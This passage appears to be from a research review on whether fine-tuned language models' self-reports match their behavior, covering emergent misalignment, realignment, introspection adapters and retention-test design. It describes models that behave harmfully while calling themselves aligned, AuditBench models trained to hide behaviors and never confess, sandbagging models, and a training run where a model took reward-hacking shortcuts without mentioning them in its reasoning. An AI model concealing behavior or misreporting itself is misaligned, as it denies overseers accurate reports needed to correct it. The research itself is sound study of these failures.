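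This link is much stronger than in most of the comparisons between finished models. One likely reason is that the checkpoints differed so much. The original models scored close to 0 on both measures, and the models trained on wrong trivia answers scored above 0.5 on both. That gap is enough to produce a high correlation even if the two measures give different results for the models in between.

### Self-assessment that recovered further than behavior

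They did disagree about the realigned trivia models. The table gives the scores at each stage, with R calculated from them.

| | Original | After wrong trivia answers | After realignment | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average harmfulness | 0.07 | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| Average self-assessment | 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4.1: harmfulness | 0.07 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| GPT-4.1: self-assessment | 0.00 | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
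| Mini: harmfulness | 0.08 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.85 |
| Mini: self-assessment | 0.00 | 0.59 | 0.26 | 0.44 |
| Nano: harmfulness | 0.07 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Nano: self-assessment | 0.06 | 0.63 | 0.17 | 0.19 |

On average, more than half of the added harmfulness remained after realignment, compared with only a fifth of the rise in self-assessed harmfulness. Most of this gap comes from the two smaller models. A developer who relied on nano's self-assessment would conclude that realignment had removed about four-fifths of the added harmfulness, when the harmfulness score shows that it had removed only a fifth. The hypothetical choices would have been just as misleading, because the realigned nano model chose the harmful option only 3% of the time.

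However, the two scales are not directly comparable, because the harmfulness score keeps only the worst of ten answers. If each answer has a probability p of being harmful, the chance that at least one of the ten is harmful is:

1 − (1 − p)^10

Suppose realignment reduces p from 50% to 10%. The chance of at least one harmful answer in ten falls only from 99.9% to 65%, even though the typical answer has improved much more. The self-assessment averages many answers, so it doesn't lag in this way. R corrects for differences in the scales' starting points and ranges, but not for this distortion. Averaging the scores of all ten answers, instead of keeping only the highest, would show how much of the gap is real.

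The gap also did not appear in the models trained on insecure code. Their average harmfulness fell from 0.39 to 0.24 after realignment, and their self-assessment fell from 0.36 to 0.23. Measured by R, self-assessment recovered slightly less than behavior. But for one of them, the mini model, harmfulness fell from 0.56 to 0.32 while self-assessment rose from 0.24 to 0.31.

Vaugrante and colleagues got a different result again from a standard questionnaire, the second version of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. They scored it so that lower numbers mean stronger moral leanings of the kind the original model had. After training on wrong trivia answers, the average rose from −0.17 to 0.09, as one would expect of a model that had become less moral. After training on insecure code, it fell to −0.29, so these models scored as more moral than the originals even though they were more harmful. Vaugrante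 and colleagues attribute the inconsistency partly to ambiguous items. It also resembles Costa and Vicente's finding that models trained on insecure code rated every moral concern high, which a tendency to pick high numbers could produce.

### Harmful models that identify as aligned

In the GPT-4.1 study, harmful training always raised self-assessed harmfulness. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, found that the effect depends on the training data and on how researchers ask the model. They fine-tuned six copies of Qwen 2.5 32B, each on one type of flawed data: risky financial advice, bad medical advice, dangerous extreme sports advice, insecure code, bad legal advice or bad security advice.

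In the main self-report test, the model read 150 pairs of descriptions of AI systems and chose the system in each pair that it resembled more. For example, one system might challenge stereotypes and decline harmful requests, while the other considers gender equality unnecessary. The order of the descriptions varied.

The copies trained on financial, medical and sports advice chose the misaligned system in 96% to 100% of trials. Their behavior matched this choice. They gave at least one harmful answer in ten tries on 87% to 93% of 350 test prompts. Weckauff and colleagues call these copies coherent-persona models.

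The copies trained on insecure code, legal advice and security advice chose the aligned system every time. Yet within ten tries, the insecure-code model gave a harmful answer to 65% of the prompts, the legal model to 92% and the security model to 97%. Weckauff and colleagues call these inverted-persona models.

The insecure-code model is the weakest example of a mismatch. It gave at least one harmful answer within ten tries on 65% of prompts, but most of its individual answers could still have been harmless. If so, its description of itself as aligned could be more accurate than the 65% rate suggests. This explanation is less convincing for the legal and security models, which produced harmful answers on at least as many prompts as most of the models that described themselves as misaligned.

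A second test supports the split. The researchers showed each model one of its own answers next to an alternative and asked which it would be more likely to write. The original Qwen model had written each alternative to be the opposite of the real answer, so one was always harmful and the other safe. The financial, sports and medical models picked their own harmful answers 99%, 93% and 88% of the time, but picked their own safe answers no more often than chance. The insecure-code model picked its own safe answers 97% of the time and its own harmful ones 14%.

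Weckauff and colleagues call this test output recognition, but a model could get these results without recognizing anything. If it chose the safer answer every time, it would score 100% on its own safe answers and 0% on its harmful ones, which is close to what the insecure-code model did. The test therefore shows which kind of answer a model attributes to itself, and in that sense its results agree with those from the choice between two AI systems.

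The researchers repeated both tests on Llama 3.1 70B and found the same division, though it was less sharp:

| Training data | AI system chosen | Own harmful answers picked | Own safe answers picked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky financial advice | Misaligned, 95% | 90% | 59% |
| Extreme sports advice | Misaligned, 81% | 81% | 59% |
| Bad medical advice | Misaligned, 76% | 67% | 57% |
| Insecure code | Aligned, 99% | 25% | 88% |
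| Bad security advice | Aligned, 90% | 30% | 71% |
| Bad legal advice | Aligned, 86% | 41% | 65% |

The first three figures in the last column are unreliable, because those models had only six to eight safe answers to test. All the fine-tuning used one random seed, so each row comes from a single training run. Still, the same three datasets produced each pattern in both model families, which is unlikely to be chance.

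### Separate directions for harm and self-assessment

Weckauff and colleagues also looked at the Qwen models' internal activations. In each fine-tuned model, they computed one direction separating harmful answers from harmless ones, and another separating answers in which the model assessed itself as misaligned from those in which it assessed itself as aligned. The two directions were nearly at right angles at every layer they examined. Classifiers trained to make one of these distinctions also couldn't reliably make the other.

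They describe this analysis as preliminary, but it suggests that a model's harmful behavior and its self-assessment can change separately, so a developer can't assume that one direction measures both. Trait-space monitoring, for example, was calibrated against harmful answers, so its success is little evidence that it also tracks self-descriptions.

The result does not explain why some models were coherent and others inverted, because the directions were nearly perpendicular in both groups. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two unrelated directions are almost always close to perpendicular anyway. The two directions also came from very different kinds of text, one from answers to provocative questions and the other from short self-ratings.

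### The same model under different questions

Both studies include models trained on insecure code, and at first their results seem to conflict. This training raised average self-assessed harmfulness from 0.02 to 0.36 in GPT-4.1 and its smaller versions, but the Qwen model trained on insecure code never identified with the misaligned AI system.

The studies differed in their questions as well as their models and training settings. Weckauff and colleagues also gave their models the four-part self-assessment from the GPT-4.1 study, this time asking whether they were aligned or misaligned. The original Qwen model scored 0.04, and the three inverted-persona models scored between 0.28 and 0.41. The graded score therefore showed a clear change in the same models that had shown none when asked to choose between two systems.

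Both results can be accurate. A score of 0.35 is below the midpoint of the scale, so the model still rates itself closer to the aligned end and chooses the aligned description when it has to pick one of two. But the score has also risen a long way from 0.04. A forced choice records only whether the model has crossed the midpoint, so it can't show how far the model has moved since the reference checkpoint, which a retention test has to measure.

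The scoring made the forced choice even less sensitive. The model answered each of the 150 items ten times, and the published result uses only the majority answer for each item. If a model chose the misaligned system in one answer out of ten, its score would almost certainly still be zero. Reporting the share of all answers would preserve more of the change without requiring any more sampling.

A weakness of the graded score is that it averages four formats that can disagree. In the GPT-4.1 study, the models trained on wrong trivia answers seemed most harmful when choosing between two words and least harmful when giving a number. Two of the four formats are forced choices, so averaging many answers may matter as much as having a graded scale.

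For a third kind of question, the researchers asked each Qwen model to predict how harmful a judge would find its answer, on a scale from 1 to 5. Every model guessed too high when its answer was harmless and too low when it was harmful. Showing the model its answer first helped only a little. The coherent and inverted models made similar errors, so a developer who used only this test would have missed the difference between them.

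### Self-assessment that changed without behavior

The opposite mismatch also occurs. *Consciousness Cluster*, an earlier project, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to claim that it was conscious and found that such models also tend to express related preferences. Weckauff and colleagues say these include preferences for more autonomy and less monitoring.

Weckauff and colleagues used 600 examples from that project, in which an assistant claims to be conscious and have feelings while still calling itself an AI. They trained Qwen on these examples first and then on the harmful financial, medical or sports advice. These models assessed themselves as more misaligned than models that had only the harmful training, but gave harmful answers to almost the same share of prompts.

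From self-report alone, one would conclude that the consciousness data had made the harmful training more damaging. But the two models had different training histories, so the comparison doesn't show self-assessment changing between two checkpoints of one run while behavior stays the same.

The order of training mattered. Training on the consciousness data after the harmful advice reduced both harmful answers and self-assessed misalignment. Data in which the assistant *denied* being conscious reduced harmful answers by a similar amount when it came last, so claiming consciousness can't fully explain the drop. Both datasets show an assistant reflecting calmly on being an AI, and Weckauff and colleagues suggest that such reflection might restore the usual assistant character.

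### Training on questionnaire answers

The experiments so far trained models on harmful or incorrect answers. In *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026) instead trained models on answers to personality questionnaires and then checked whether their behavior changed to match. The dark triad consists of narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others for personal gain).

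The researchers turned questionnaire items into prompts and paired each with the answer that most strongly expressed the trait, either "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree". They balanced the two answers so that the models could not simply learn to agree. Other datasets used the opposite answers to teach models to reject the traits. The Machiavellian dataset had only 36 items. The researchers fine-tuned seven models from OpenAI, Google and Meta on each of eight datasets, producing 56 fine-tuned models.

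The researchers then used a different questionnaire, the Short Dark Triad, which shares no items with the training data. They also gave the models moral dilemmas and situations in which lying would bring a gain at someone else's expense. The table compares the models trained on Machiavellian answers with the originals.

| | Original models | After Machiavellian training |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated Machiavellianism (1–5) | 2.73 | 4.22 |
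| Approved harm that served a greater good | 49.6% | 71.2% |
| Approved harm that nothing could justify | 22.3% | 54.0% |
| Selfish lies, out of three chances | 1.03 | 1.43 |

Self-report and the other measures therefore changed together, but the change was less specific than the dataset names suggest. Models trained on narcissistic or psychopathic answers also scored highest on Machiavellianism, so the questionnaire scores did not reliably show which trait the researchers had trained.

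The agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the tasks resemble questionnaires. The model reads a short description and answers with one character to say what it would do, and its choice has no consequences. Lulla and colleagues acknowledge that the models had overfitted to short answers and were less able to follow instructions. A model that answered at random would, on average, approve of harm half the time and tell 1.5 lies out of three, so some of the increase in lies and in unjustifiable harm could be noise. Random answers can't explain why approval of harm for a greater good rose from about half to 71%, but a habit of answering "yes" could.

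An ordinary conversation or a task with tools would be a stronger test of whether the questionnaire training had changed behavior, because a model could learn to give antisocial answers whenever a prompt looks like a test item while remaining polite and honest with users.

### Agreement and disagreement across the cases

The table brings these cases together with one from Baines and colleagues' experiment, in which models chose ships for a trading company.

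| What changed | Case | Self-report | Behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | GPT-4.1 after wrong trivia answers (Vaugrante and colleagues) | Self-assessed harmfulness rose from 0.00 to 0.64 | Harmfulness rose from 0.07 to 0.80 |
| Both | Qwen after bad financial, medical or sports advice (Weckauff and colleagues) | Chose the misaligned system in 96–100% of trials | 87–93% of prompts drew a harmful answer in ten tries |
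| Both | Seven models after Machiavellian answers (Lulla and colleagues) | Self-rated Machiavellianism rose from 2.73 to 4.22 | Approval of unjustifiable harm rose from 22% to 54% |
| Behavior only, by forced choice | Qwen after insecure code or bad legal or security advice (Weckauff and colleagues) | Always chose the aligned system, though graded scores rose | 65–97% of prompts drew a harmful answer in ten tries |
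| Behavior only | Adding 2% of examples that favored profit (Baines and colleagues) | Stated preference for rules about the same | Followed the charter in 13% of conflicts instead of 90% |
| Self-report only | Qwen with consciousness data before harmful advice (Weckauff and colleagues) | Higher self-assessed misalignment than without that data | Almost no difference |
| Self-report recovered further | GPT-4.1 nano, realigned after wrong trivia answers (Vaugrante and colleagues) | A fifth of the rise remained | Four-fifths of the rise remained |

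The number of rows for each pattern doesn't show how common it is, because researchers chose the datasets. Using a different instrument can also move a case to a different row. If Weckauff and colleagues had used only the graded self-assessment, they might have reported that all six Qwen models' self-assessments reflected their misalignment to some degree.

The most dangerous rows for a developer are those where the model behaves worse than its self-report suggests. These rows include models whose self-description barely changed and one model that had apparently recovered. A developer who relied on a questionnaire could therefore miss both the original damage and the fact that a repair had failed.

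### From harmful data to ordinary fine-tuning

These experiments show that a model's self-reports can stop matching its behavior during fine-tuning. But few developers would deliberately train a model on insecure code or false trivia, so the results can't establish how often this happens when a company trains a model on its customer-service conversations.

Even fine-tuning on harmful data does not always have broad effects. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. Stopping training early avoided it in most cases while keeping over 90% of the improvement on the intended task. Weckauff and colleagues found harmful behavior in much smaller models, perhaps partly because their prompts encouraged it and they counted the worst of ten answers.

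Fine-tuning on harmless data can greatly weaken a model's refusals. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3 on only 100 ordinary examples from Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions. Afterward, attempts to get harmful answers succeeded 75.4% of the time against the standard model. Against two specially aligned versions, the rate rose from zero to 59.6% and 85.7%. Two other abilities that the models had acquired declined much less, so a test of the new task or of general skills would probably not reveal how much the refusals had weakened.

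*Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of self-report after ordinary training. The researchers collected 213 fine-tuned versions of two models, one Qwen and one Gemma, from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Developers had trained these versions for many purposes, most of them not necessarily related to safety. The researchers measured how each version's responses to harmful requests in 13 categories, such as fraud and cyberattacks, differed from the original model's. They then asked the fine-tuned models whether they had become safer, become riskier or stayed about the same.

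The models named the right direction 13% to 32% of the time, depending on the model family and the test set. Random guessing would have scored 33%, and always giving the most common answer would have scored 44% to 65%. A model would score about the same as these models did if it gave nearly the same answer to every question, regardless of whether or how its behavior had changed.

This question is harder than the ones in the GPT-4.1 study. The models had to describe how they differed from an earlier version of themselves that they could not consult. Vaugrante and colleagues instead asked each checkpoint what it was like now and compared the answers themselves. Models that fail at the first task might still do well at the second. Yoshida and colleagues' results are a reason not to ask a fine-tuned model how it has changed, but they don't show whether giving both versions the same questionnaire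 would have detected the differences.

They also trained add-on modules that help a model report such changes. On models and categories left out of its training, the best module was right 56% of the time for Qwen and 52% for Gemma. Always giving the most common answer would have been right 48% and 51% of the time, so the improvement for Gemma was negligible.

In the GPT-4.1 study, average harmfulness rose from 0.07 to 0.71 after fine-tuning on wrong trivia answers. A self-assessment that detects a change that large could easily miss a rise to 0.12. All of these experiments also began with ordinary assistants and mostly measured harm, but a model trained to be unusually frank might lose that trait without becoming harmful.

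## Why self-report and behavior come apart

Self-report and behavior sometimes disagree because of the test itself. A response style can distort the scores, or the questionnaire can change what the model does later in the conversation. The explanations below concern the model instead, and each predicts a different result when further training changes the model's behavior.

| Explanation | What the self-report should do |
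|---|---|
| The model describes AI assistants in general | Stay the same, whatever the behavior does |
| The model describes an earlier version of itself | Match the old behavior for a while |
| Accurate self-report takes longer to develop than the behavior | Become accurate only after the behavior has mostly settled |
| Training acted on the report directly | Change even if the behavior does not |
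| Report and behavior both come from one character | Change together with the behavior |

More than one of these could be true of the same model.

### Answers about AI assistants in general

Language models learn a lot about AI assistants from their training text. A model could use this general knowledge to answer a question about itself, without any information about its own behavior. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested this possibility with nine behavioral evaluations on subjects such as demographic bias, sycophancy, reward hacking and lying under pressure.

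Each evaluation was divided into conditions. In the sycophancy test, each condition was an academic subject, and the test measured how often the model gave up a correct answer when a user pushed back. The model then predicted its own rate for each condition. Its score was the correlation between the predicted and actual rates, so a model that predicted the same rate for every condition scored 0. Llama 3.3 70B scored 0 on the sycophancy test because it predicted that it would never give in on any subject.

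The study had 12 model entries. Six were small and mid-sized models, and the other six were Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each tested with and without reasoning. The table shows the average scores for questions about the model itself and for questions about capable AI agents in general.

| Information in the question | About itself | About AI agents in general |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 |
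| The exact test items | 0.24 | 0.28 |

Seeing the test items helped predict a model's behavior, but asking the model about itself did not. The average of other models' predictions about themselves predicted a model's behavior better (0.35) than the model's own predictions did (0.24). The other models' actual behavior predicted it better still (0.53). When Blandfort and Pawar gave each model a record of its own past behavior, its predictions scored 0.19, while those of a separate model that read the same record scored 0.28.

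Poor self-prediction would mean little if all models behaved alike, because there would be nothing distinctive to report. Blandfort and Pawar therefore estimated how much of the variation in each test was specific to one model:

model-specific share = 1 − (r / c)²

Here r is the correlation between a model's rates and the average rates of the other models, and c is the highest correlation that the noise in the data allows. The share was about 0.04 on a test of academic knowledge, since models tend to do badly on the same subjects. It was as high as 0.97 on the two tests of whether AI agents follow a company's policies, but self-reports scored only 0.01 and 0.08 on them.

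Asking a model about itself consistently made its answers more flattering. On the six tests where a high rate is harmful, models predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. On the knowledge test, where a high rate is good, they predicted higher rates for themselves. Overall, their self-reports understated harmful behavior.

The answers were also consistent when the researchers repeated the questions, with reliabilities of 0.8 to 0.95. A generic self-report would therefore stay stable under fine-tuning even if the model's behavior changed, and a developer could wrongly conclude that the model had kept its personality and values. This fits the results for Baines and colleagues' ship-choosing models, which stated about the same preference for rules whether or not they usually followed the charter.

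Generic answers can't fully explain the self-reports of the GPT-4.1 model trained on wrong trivia answers, because its self-assessed harmfulness rose sharply along with its harmful behavior. This finding is compatible with Blandfort and Pawar's main results because those compare situations within an unchanged model. If fine-tuning raised a model's actual and predicted rates by 30 points in every situation, the correlation between them across situations would stay the same, even though the self-report had followed the change perfectly.

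### Descriptions of an earlier version

A self-report could also be specific to the model but out of date. Maiya and colleagues' character training includes thousands of responses in which the model writes about itself. If a developer later trains the model only on code, the new data may change its behavior without changing how it describes itself.

Training the model on an up-to-date record of its behavior seems like an obvious remedy, but this can change the behavior again. Blandfort and Pawar call this a fixed-point problem. Suppose a model gives in to users 30% of the time, and a developer trains it to say so. If the training also makes it give in 45% of the time, its new self-description is already wrong, and training it to say 45% may change the behavior once more. The description stays accurate only if:

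behavior after training on record B = B

Blandfort and Pawar did one round of this training on four models, using records of how readily each model agreed with statements. They compared each model's predictions with its behavior before and after training. The first column of figures gives the average change in behavior, and the other two are correlations.

| Model | Change in behavior | Match with old behavior | Match with new behavior |
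|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.04 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.05 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.12 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.93 |

After the training, all four models predicted their own behavior better than before, and two of them barely changed their behavior. Qwen's predictions lagged as expected, matching its old behavior better than its new behavior. Blandfort and Pawar say that Llama also partly described its earlier self, but by these figures its predictions matched its new behavior much better than its old behavior. The training clearly can change the behavior that models are learning to describe, but the evidence that their self-descriptions then lag behind is mixed.

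After realignment, GPT-4.1 nano's self-assessment recovered much further than its behavior did. This is also evidence against a general lag in self-assessment, because an out-of-date self-assessment would have remained harmful after the behavior improved.

Training a model to predict its individual answers doesn't solve the problem either. In another experiment, Blandfort and Pawar trained models on 30,000 examples to predict features of their own responses. Llama's accuracy on new kinds of behavior rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, but the correlation between its descriptions of its general tendencies and its actual behavior rose only from 0.18 to 0.19. Personality questionnaires mostly cover general tendencies, so a model could become much better at predicting its next answer without answering a questionnaire any more accurately.

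### Self-report that becomes accurate later

Accurate self-report can also develop during training without any examples of it. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, trained Qwen3 models to make choices for 100 fictional characters, such as which washing machine Gregor Samsa would buy. Each character had hidden weights for five attributes, and the correct choice was the option with the higher value:

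value = sum of (weight × attribute on a scale from 0 to 1)

Suppose Samsa's weights are −100 for noise and −50 for price, and two machines are equal on the other three attributes. A quiet, expensive machine with 0.2 for noise and 0.8 for price has a value of −60. A noisier, cheaper one with 0.6 for noise and 0.1 for price has a value of −65, so Samsa would choose the first. The training data contained only choices like this one, not the weights.

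The researchers then worked out from the model's choices which weights it was using. In separate conversations, they asked the model to state the weights. This gave them two measures:

- Decision performance is the correlation between the hidden weights and the weights inferred from the choices.
- Faithfulness is the correlation between the weights inferred from the choices and the weights the model stated.

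They compared two checkpoints of a model with 32 billion parameters:

| | Step 1,000 | Step 3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Decision performance | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Faithfulness | 0.25 | 0.83 |

Between steps 1,000 and 3,000, the model's choices improved modestly, while its descriptions of them became far more accurate. A questionnaire given at both checkpoints would have recorded a large change in self-description, mostly because the model reported its behavior more accurately, not because it behaved differently. Measurement invariance fails because the same answer is much better evidence of behavior at step 3,000 than at step 1,000.

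Atkinson and colleagues link the improvement to where the network stores the preferences. They removed the trained additions to the model's 64 layers in sequence and found that the later checkpoint depended on layers five or six places earlier. They suggest that the network can describe a preference only if the preference is stored early enough for the network's existing language abilities to use it. In a 40-layer model, training only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers produced more accurate self-reports than training all of them.

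Mukherjee and colleagues reduced the spread of unsafe behavior by training only the later layers. If it also matters how deep in the model character traits are stored, the same precaution might make the model's self-reports less accurate.

The delay didn't occur in every case. The 4-billion and 8-billion-parameter models learned to make the right choices but ended with negative faithfulness, which the researchers can't explain. A 31-billion-parameter Gemma model reported its preferences accurately without a similar delay. When the researchers let the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model reason before answering, its faithfulness stayed fairly high throughout training. The preferences belonged to fictional characters, so the experiment doesn't show how accurately a model would describe its own default character.

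Atkinson and colleagues also looked for a way to tell accurate reports from lucky ones. They scored how much each part of a trained adapter contributed to making choices and to reporting preferences. The similarity between the two patterns averaged 0.34 in 32 models that reported accurately and 0.08 in 32 that did not. This suggests that the accurate models relied more on the same parts of the adapter for both tasks. But the two groups' similarity scores overlapped, so a low score for one model would not show that its self-report was wrong.

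### Training that acts on the report

Training can also change what a model says about its behavior more than it changes the behavior. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning, so the model could avoid the penalty by not mentioning a shortcut there.

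*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions increased by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, unmentioned shortcuts became about four times as common. In a comparable run without access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which supports Google's view that the penalty caused the decline.

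This was a small run that did not contribute to any released model. Its percentages also describe reasoning text, which a model writes while working on a task, so they can't be applied to questionnaires, which cover the model's character in general.

Something similar can happen to self-reports, however. *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used AuditBench, a set of 56 models trained to have hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or promoting Russia's interests, and not to confess to them. The paper examined two of these models closely. Neither ever admitted its behavior when asked directly, although both still showed it.

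Ordinary training could have a weaker version of this effect. Jung and colleagues suggested this to explain why sexism scores did not predict the wording of reference letters. The Qwen models trained on claims of consciousness also fit this explanation, because data about how an assistant describes itself changed their self-assessment but hardly affected their harmful behavior. GPT-4.1 nano fits less well, because its realignment data was correct trivia answers, which did not reward any particular self-description.

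### One character behind the words and actions

The explanations so far deal mainly with why self-report and behavior disagree. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers a theory that can also explain why they often agree. It proposes that a language model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, including real people, fictional people and AI systems. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, and users mostly interact with that character.

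On this view, training on a response makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give it. A character who slips security flaws into code without being asked may well be malicious, so training on insecure code can produce harmful behavior elsewhere. If the user's prompt asks for insecure code, a character who writes it is merely following instructions. As the theory predicts, models trained on that version of the data do not become broadly misaligned.

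If fine-tuning selects a character for the model to play, the model's self-reports are part of that character. Training on wrong trivia answers might select a character that gives harmful advice and also calls itself harmful. Its self-report and behavior would agree because both fit the character, and the model would not need to observe its own behavior.

Some false self-descriptions support this view. Marks and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies" when explaining why people crave sugar. Another Claude model, running a vending machine business, told a customer it was wearing a navy blazer. These statements suit a human character but can't be accurate observations of a computer program.

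Descriptions of a model can also influence its behavior. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained a model on statements that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to act as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although the training had included no examples of it doing so. After character training, a model's self-reports could therefore match its behavior partly because statements about the character shape what the model does.

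The mismatched cases are harder to explain. Weckauff and colleagues' inverted-persona models behaved harmfully but identified with the aligned AI system. The theory could accommodate this by supposing that training had selected a liar, or a careless person who means well. But a careless person could also give bad medical advice, and the model trained on such advice identified with the misaligned system. Because the theory can fit either result afterward, it doesn't predict which kind of data will make self-report differ from behavior.

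Marks and colleagues also discuss models that contradict themselves. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, said that 3 + 5 = 8 was incorrect and then that it was correct. They suggest that the model had learned conflicting things about the Assistant and failed to combine them into a believable character. A fine-tuned model might similarly fail to reconcile an older description of the Assistant as harmless with newer examples of it causing harm. Weckauff and colleagues found nearly perpendicular directions for harmful behavior and self-assessment, which is compatible with this explanation but doesn't show that it happened.

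The theory also may not cover all of a model's behavior. Marks and colleagues leave open whether a model could have goals that don't belong to the Assistant or any other character it simulates. If it did, even an accurate description of the Assistant could miss behavior that came from those goals.

### Training models to report what they learned

The strongest case for self-report comes from methods that train models to give better ones. Shenoy and colleagues' introspection adapter is a small set of added weights that makes a fine-tuned model describe what it has learned. They built it in three steps:

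1. They fine-tuned many copies of one model, each with a known behavior, such as downplaying fire risks.
2. They trained a single adapter on all the copies, so that each copy described its own behavior when the adapter was attached.
3. They used direct preference optimization to favor accurate descriptions over invented ones.

They could then attach the adapter to other models fine-tuned from the same original model. On AuditBench, an AI investigator that used the adapter identified the hidden behavior 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool. Without the investigator, the adapter produced at least one correct description for 50 of the 56 models.

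This is hard to explain if the models contain no usable information about their own behavior. Even a minimal version of the adapter, which added one fixed vector to the activations at a single layer, more than doubled the rate of correct descriptions in a smaller model. Shenoy and colleagues conclude that the adapter brings out an ability the models already have. A model could therefore have information about its own behavior and still fail to express it in an ordinary self-report.

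The adapter also produces descriptions of behaviors a model doesn't have. Shenoy and colleagues report a high rate of these false positives, many of which repeat behaviors from the adapter's training. With the adapter, 33.0% of answers from two models that sandbagged, or deliberately underperformed, described some form of sandbagging, compared with 15.8% of answers from similar models that did not sandbag.

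Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, instead train a new adapter for each model they want to examine. They first run the fine-tuned model on its own training prompts and on ordinary prompts, and subtract the average activations to find a direction for the learned behavior. They then train the adapter on general questions such as "Is there anything unusual about how you respond?" The training minimizes three terms:

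total loss = text loss + behavior loss + 10 × coherence loss

The text loss keeps the answers similar to ordinary self-descriptions. The behavior loss pushes the activations toward the learned behavior, and the coherence loss encourages the model to describe that behavior instead of performing it. Without the coherence loss, a model trained to switch to French might answer in French.

Kutsyk and Zieliński tested the method on eight fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-14B, seven with a hidden behavior and one without. They asked each model 100 questions, five times each, and counted a question as a hit if at least one of the five answers described the target behavior.

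| | Task-specific adapter | Introspection adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Average hit rate | 0.66 | 0.39 |
| Answers describing a wrong behavior | 29% | 59% |

The introspection adapter's hit rate also varied widely, from 1.00 for a model that inserted French phrases into English replies to 0.00 for one that switched to French entirely. The task-specific adapter's hit rate never fell below 0.10, but it requires the fine-tuning data and a separate training run for each model.

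In one experiment, they saved five checkpoints of a single model as it learned to answer in French after a hidden trigger, and scored the behavior from 0 (not learned) to 1 (fully learned). At steps 10 and 100, the behavior scored 0.00 and 0.26, and the hit rate was at most 0.08. From step 120 on, the behavior scored at least 0.70 and the hit rate was above 0.50. All five checkpoints used the same training recipe, so the reports evidently depended on what the model had learned and not only on the data. This is direct evidence that self-report can follow a change between checkpoints, though only for one unusual and easily described behavior.

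Neither method changes the checkpoint permanently. Kutsyk and Zieliński keep its weights frozen while they train the adapter, and researchers can remove either kind of adapter before testing behavior. This avoids the fixed-point problem, since the report describes the model without the adapter. But the model produces the report with the adapter attached, so the report doesn't show how the checkpoint would describe itself without it. The task-specific adapter also pushes the activations in a direction the researchers chose, and it sometimes makes the model perform the behavior instead of reporting it.

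Character traits would be harder to detect than most of these behaviors. Shenoy and colleagues' adapter described a behavior in 22% to 26% of its answers when fine-tuning had added the behavior, but in only 8% to 10% when the original model already had it. An adapter built from the reference checkpoint might therefore miss much of the character that a developer wanted to track.

The task-specific method has a related problem. It finds a behavior by subtracting activations on ordinary prompts from activations on the training prompts, but a trained character should show in both, so the subtraction could remove it. Kutsyk and Zieliński had this problem with a model that had begun to bring up German nationalism, and they solved it by taking the ordinary activations from the model before fine-tuning. For a trained character, those activations would come from the checkpoint before character training.

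## How to design a retention test and read conflicting results

A researcher usually can't tell in advance whether a model's self-report will match its behavior. A retention test therefore needs more than one instrument, and a way to distinguish real conflicts between their results from noise.

### How much scores vary without a change in character

*Do AI Personas Grow?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a study of how life events such as a promotion or a divorce affect the characters that models play. To estimate the noise floor, the researchers had eight models each play 100 personas and fill in the Big Five Inventory twice, in separate conversations, with no event in between. The average absolute change in a trait score was 0.025 to 0.080 points on the five-point scale, depending on the model. The researchers did not fine-tune the models, and they only described the events in the prompt.

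After an event and a written reflection on it, the average change was 0.100 to 0.237 points. For GPT-5.5 it was 0.100, but retesting alone had produced a change of 0.064, so the excess was only 0.036. The average retest change is too low a threshold for judging a single score, because many retest changes exceed it. Wang and colleagues used the 95th percentile of the retest changes instead.

These models answered the questionnaire at temperature zero. As *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) points out, repeated runs at this setting differ only because of leftover randomness in servers and hardware, so the runs are not independent samples. A test at a higher temperature needs its own noise floor. Results can also differ between servers, and Kaplan found differences of up to about 3 percentage points for the same model.

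Rewording the questions shows how much a score depends on their phrasing. Kaplan wrote each question six ways, but the six answers to a question aren't independent, and treating them as if they were would have understated the variance of some comparisons by a factor of three. Kaplan therefore resampled whole questions. A program drew questions at random, with repeats allowed, kept all the paraphrases of each one, and recalculated the change in score. It repeated this 10,000 times, and the spread of the results gave a confidence interval.

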